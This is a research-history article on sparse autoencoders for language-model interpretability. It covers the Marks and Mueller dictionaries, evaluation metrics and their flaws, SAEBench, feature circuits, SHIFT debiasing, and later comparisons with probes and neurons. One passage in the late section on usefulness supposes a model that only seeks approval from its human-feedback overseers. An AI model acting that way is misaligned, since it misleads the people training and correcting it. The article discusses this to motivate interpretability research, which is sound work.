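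The same problem affects the earlier sets. In 1_32768, the layer 0 dictionary recovers 94.6% of the loss and the layer 2 dictionary only 72.4%. But if zero ablation does the same damage as in the table above, inserting the layer 0 dictionary adds about 0.5 to the loss and inserting the layer 2 dictionary only about 0.25, so the dictionary with the much better score is probably the more harmful one. Deleting layer 5 does a lot of damage, which may also explain why loss recovered, unlike most of the other measures, did not get worse in the later layers.

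The percentage of loss recovered is even less reliable for comparing dictionaries from different parts of the model. Three dictionaries in 10_32768 each recover 95% of the loss, but the layer 4 attention-output dictionary adds 0.01 to the loss, the layer 1 MLP-output dictionary adds 0.06, and the dictionary for the residual stream after layer 4 adds 0.48. Marks considered the MLP and attention dictionaries pretty good and the residual-stream dictionaries a mixed bag, although every residual-stream dictionary recovers at least 92%.

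Zero ablation is especially damaging in the residual stream because it deletes everything the earlier layers have computed. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. Against a zero-ablation baseline, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that scores with different baselines are not comparable.

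Percentage alive has a different weakness, because a sample of 8,192 tokens is too small to catch most rare features. A feature must activate on about one token in 12,000 to have an even chance of being counted as alive. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead only if it stays off for 10 million tokens, and a feature that activates on one token in 100,000 would activate about 100 times in that many. The figures of 12% to 23% for 1_32768 are therefore probably too low. They may also exaggerate the contrast with 0_8192, because a higher L1 penalty tends to make features rarer and so more likely to be missed.

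### Do better scores mean better features?

An SAE can have excellent statistics and still be useless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features assigns a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, without revealing anything about how the model represents information.

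Karvonen and colleagues, including Marks, tested over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight metrics to see whether the usual measures predict usefulness in practice. One of these metrics, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it also learns to rely on gender. The researchers then remove a few SAE features related to gender. If these features capture gender cleanly, the classifier should get better at telling professors from nurses among people of both genders.

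An SAE's trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably predict its other results. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself. They reconstructed somewhat worse than two other types at the same L0, but did best on five of the eight metrics when L0 was between 40 and 200. ReLU SAEs, the type that Marks and Mueller trained, recovered the least loss, but the largest ones, with an L0 above 200, were the best at representing a concept with a single feature.

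These results may not carry over to Pythia-70M. Most come from Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model. Matryoshka SAEs' advantage in spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M, which is closer in size. Karvonen and colleagues thought small models might represent concepts such as professions too weakly for some of the tests to work.

The benchmark also has problems of its own. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its evaluations in three ways:

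- **Repeating the test.** Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Most scores barely changed, but at one setting, targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether different concepts have separate features, had a standard deviation equal to 23% of its average score.
- **Comparing similar SAEs.** Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics could confidently tell the variants apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.
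- **Checking against known features.** Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known and added an artificial SAE that represented its features perfectly. Spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true features.

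Scores on both tests at their broadest settings also fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these tests. This weakens part of the evidence from SAEBench, since spurious correlation removal was one of the tests that favoured Matryoshka SAEs.

There is other evidence that SAEs with better reconstruction don't always learn better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

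Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap with synthetic activations built from 3,200 features. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

They then tested how well an SAE could score on Gemma 2 2B if it was not free to learn its features. They trained one version with its decoder directions frozen at random values, one with its encoder directions frozen at random values, and one whose decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted versions did about as well as fully trained SAEs in automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69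 against 0.72), and in changing one fact in the model without disturbing related ones (0.73 against 0.72).

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different restricted versions, and the version with fixed random decoder directions scored only about 0.55 on changing facts. In the paper's statistical tests, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing facts.

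The 0.8 limit also leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature's direction that is unrelated to that starting point. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which caps the second similarity at about 0.31, the score for detecting concepts fell to 0.64 and the score for changing facts fell to 0.68. The full SAE scored 0.72 on both tests. Because these scores are so close, a good result is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Marks and Mueller had no such baseline for their impression that 1_32768 was more interpretable.

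## What was later built on the dictionaries and the code?

In March 2024, Marks and Mueller published *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the project for which they had needed the dictionaries, with four co-authors. The paper, later presented at the ICLR 2025 conference, uses SAE features to try to explain a language model's behaviour. The twelve original dictionaries covered only MLP outputs, so the team trained new ones for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. These match the 10_32768 set in size and coverage.

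### Finding the features that cause a behaviour

The main test case was subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". The researchers measured this preference as

m = log P(are) − log P(is)

For each feature, they asked how much m would change if the model read "The teacher" but the feature took the value a′ that it has on "The teachers", instead of its own value a. They call this change the feature's indirect effect. Measuring it directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, and the SAEs have over half a million features between them. The researchers therefore estimated it from the gradient:

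indirect effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Suppose a feature for singular nouns has the value 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and m falls by 0.4 for each unit of the feature's activation. The estimate is (0 − 3) × (−0.4) = 1.2, so switching the feature off moves the model towards "are". A single gradient computation gives such an estimate for every feature. These estimates were too low in some early parts of the model, so the researchers instead used gradients at ten points between the two values. They kept the features with large effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way. The remaining features and connections form the circuit.

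These SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, which a circuit built only from reconstructions would leave out with no sign of the omission. The team therefore wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus an error vector, x = x̂ + ε, and treated the error as another node that a circuit could include. Features and errors together reproduce the original model exactly, and a circuit's heavy reliance on error nodes shows how much the SAEs have missed.

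To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to average values and measured how much of the model's preference remained. They started from layer 2 because earlier layers mostly handle specific words. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

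*Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the node counts make the SAEs look better than they should. Each error node counts as one node, even though it is a vector of 512 numbers. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream made the circuits perform much worse, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

The team also labelled a smaller circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of it, and others promote the matching verb forms. The circuit can be read as an algorithm, but its 86 nodes reproduced only 21% of the model's preference for the matching verb form.

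### Circuits made of neurons

The comparison with neurons looks weaker now than it did in 2024. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors it studies, such as one of the 512 numbers in an MLP output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the hidden neurons inside the MLP layer are a better baseline. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which encourages meaningful directions to line up with single hidden neurons but not with single coordinates of the output.

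Arora and colleagues built on the code from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to repeat the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP, a better way of estimating effects, eliminated the remaining difference in size. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that holds for the current input, and needs one gradient computation where the older method used ten. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

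They also traced how a chat version of Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From a circuit of 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

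These results don't overturn the figures for Pythia-70M. Llama 3.1 8B has over 100 times as many parameters and a different type of MLP layer, which Arora and colleagues suspect makes its neurons sparser. The Gemma measurements described earlier also suggest that small models are less sparse. But the comparison of 1,500 neurons with 100 nodes is poor evidence that SAEs beat a model's hidden neurons, because the experiment did not use hidden neurons.

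### Removing a bias from a classifier

The most practical result in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is the method SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The team tested it on a task that SAEBench later adapted for its spurious correlation test. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

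The researchers then found the 67-feature circuit behind the classifier's answers. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. They could also retrain the classifier afterwards on the same biased data. "Worst group" in the table is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

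| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

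SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the balanced labels, which SHIFT never used. The fairest competitor is concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a set of concept vectors and also removed much of the bias. The researchers could not run SHIFT on neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable, so they used the balanced labels to pick 55 neurons. Even with those labels, the neurons did much worse, although the paper again uses "neurons" in its broad sense here.

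The experiment covers one bias in one very small model. The people who judged the features had also designed the experiment and knew that gender was the problem, so the test was easier than finding a bias nobody suspects. Chanin's criticism of the SAEBench version is about using it to rank SAEs, and does not cast doubt on the gains in the table.

### What became of the repository

*Sparse Feature Circuits* named the cost of training SAEs as the main obstacle to using its methods on larger models. The dictionary_learning repository lowered that cost. Adam Karvonen joined as a developer, and the README by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller lists separate training procedures for several types of SAE. Most of the additions replace the L1 penalty or limit its side effects, such as the shrinkage that turned 5 into 4.95 in the toy case:

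- **Gated SAEs** separate the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of how strong it is.
- **TopK SAEs**, from Gao and colleagues, keep the k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero. The researcher chooses L0 directly and needs no L1 penalty.
- **BatchTopK SAEs** apply the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.
- **JumpReLU SAEs** use learned thresholds, as Anthropic's January 2025 recipe does.

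The developers later added Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, including Karvonen, proposed in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). As an ordinary SAE's dictionary gets larger, general features tend to split into specific ones, or specific features absorb parts of the general ones. The nested training described earlier counters this because the smallest group needs general features.

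A user can add a new type of SAE to the code in a single file of about 350 lines. The developers reported that training six SAEs with about 16,000 features each on Gemma 2 2B, using 200 million tokens, takes about six hours on a consumer graphics card and costs about $1.20. They recommended the code for experiments and new designs, but warned that it could not train across several graphics cards. The code also connects to SAEBench, so a researcher can train an SAE and compare it with published baselines.

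In May 2026, PyPI (2025), the index from which Python users install packages, listed only version 0.1.0 of the project, from February 2025, but researchers still use the code. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Qwen3-8B, a model with over 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Its recipe warms up the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps, as Marks and Mueller did, but it replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK and adds a loss term to revive dead features.

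Others have adapted the repository. The jkminder fork adds crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for two models. Its example compares Gemma 2 2B with its chat-trained version, and the features can help show what that training changed. Ecosyste.ms records another fork, by David Chanin, whose README describes no additions.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also used the dictionaries themselves, running 20,000 text samples from The Pile through Pythia-70M and the 10_32768 set. It added up how strongly each feature activated, then estimated from the entropy of those totals how many features each part of the model uses.

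Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compared Marks and Mueller's residual-stream dictionaries for layers 3 and 4 with TopK SAEs of the same width that EleutherAI had released for the same model. EleutherAI's SAEs left 12.6% and 16.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.4% and 21.7% for Marks and Mueller's. They also used fewer features, with at most 16 active per token, while Marks and Mueller's average over 60 according to the README.

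The older design did better in another respect. Li switched off one feature at a time and measured how the features in the next layer changed. In a TopK SAE, a feature just outside the top k has an activation of zero, but a small change can bring it into the top k and make its activation jump to a much higher value. When the set of active features changed, features entering or leaving it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the TopK SAEs. In Marks and Mueller's ReLU SAEs, where activations rise smoothly from zero, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%. Gradient-based graphs usually keep the set of active features fixed, so they miss much more of the change in TopK SAEs.

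Li corrected most of this by selecting the top k features again after estimating the change. On one pair of EleutherAI's SAEs, the typical error in the predicted feature activations fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the corrected activations gave worse predictions of the model's output on subject-verb agreement.

### Other open releases

Several other groups released SAEs after December 2023, most of them with no documented connection to Marks and Mueller's release. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom published twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom credited Neel Nanda's buffer, Arthur Conmy's post on training tricks and advice from Anthropic. Each SAE had about 25,000 features, and replacing the model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3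 to at most 3.57.

Like Marks and Mueller, Bloom had trouble with very frequent features that made the statistics look better than the SAEs were. Starting the decoder offset at the geometric median of the activations, a central point that outliers barely move, seemed to help. Bloom first attributed the small number of dead features in large part to ghost grads. Within a day, a reader found that the public code mistakenly applied ReLU before the exponential, so the dead features got no gradient. Bloom then concluded that there were few dead features largely because the new dictionaries were smaller.

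Bloom's code grew into SAELens, now the main alternative to dictionary_learning. The *training saes* section of Decode Research's SAELens documentation covers standard, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used SAELens to train SAEs in three sizes, from 4,096 to 65,536 features. dictionary_learning can also load JumpReLU SAEs from SAELens.

OpenAI's June 2024 release of SAEs and code for GPT-2 small has only a slight documented link to Marks and Mueller's work. Gao and colleagues list *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* among their references. EleutherAI wrote its own training library and trained its Pythia-70M SAEs on 8.2 billion tokens, about four times as many as were used for the 10_32768 set. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. Better dictionaries have replaced Marks's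 for most purposes, as he had expected.

### Did SAEs turn out to be useful?

Once good SAEs were available for larger models, researchers could compare them with simpler tools, usually linear probes, which are classifiers trained directly on a model's activations using labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes in four difficult settings: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. They also seemed good at exposing spurious correlations and mislabelled data, but the researchers later got similar results without SAEs.

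Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and hoped SAE features would generalize better to new kinds of prompts. Linear probes did better there too, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

Marks has often argued that interpretability will be useful mainly where people cannot collect good labelled data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives an example from the training of advanced models with human feedback. If every behaviour the overseer approves of is also good, the training data cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that only seeks approval. Most of the 2025 tests had usable labels, which favours probes, so the results are strong evidence against SAEs as general-purpose classifiers but weaker evidence against methods like SHIFT. The finding on spurious correlations is harder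 to reconcile with Marks's view, because SHIFT is meant to find such correlations.

In one commercial case, the research company Tilde reported better results with SAE features than with directions from supervised probes. Its client Benchify used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to expose bugs. Benchify needed tests without regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, but better prompts had failed, and so had asking a second model to rewrite the answers. Tilde used SAE features to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them.

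Marks thought that, if the report was right, this would be the first known use of SAEs on a real-world problem. He was surprised that the labelled data had been so hard to get, since making it seemed "tricky and annoying" rather than impossible. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data. He was more surprised that steering had worked better than prompting. He guessed that larger models would follow the instructions well enough to make this fix unnecessary, and he wanted to know whether Benchify would deploy it.

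By 2026 the case for SAEs had become harder to make. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits had left out hidden neurons as a baseline, so nobody knows how much SAEs add beyond neurons. They recommend getting as much as possible from neurons first. The neuron studies from Goodfire and Anthropic and the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, add to the doubt. Comparing two models with a crosscoder is among the uses least affected by the negative results, because researchers who don't yet know what has changed can't label examples of it.
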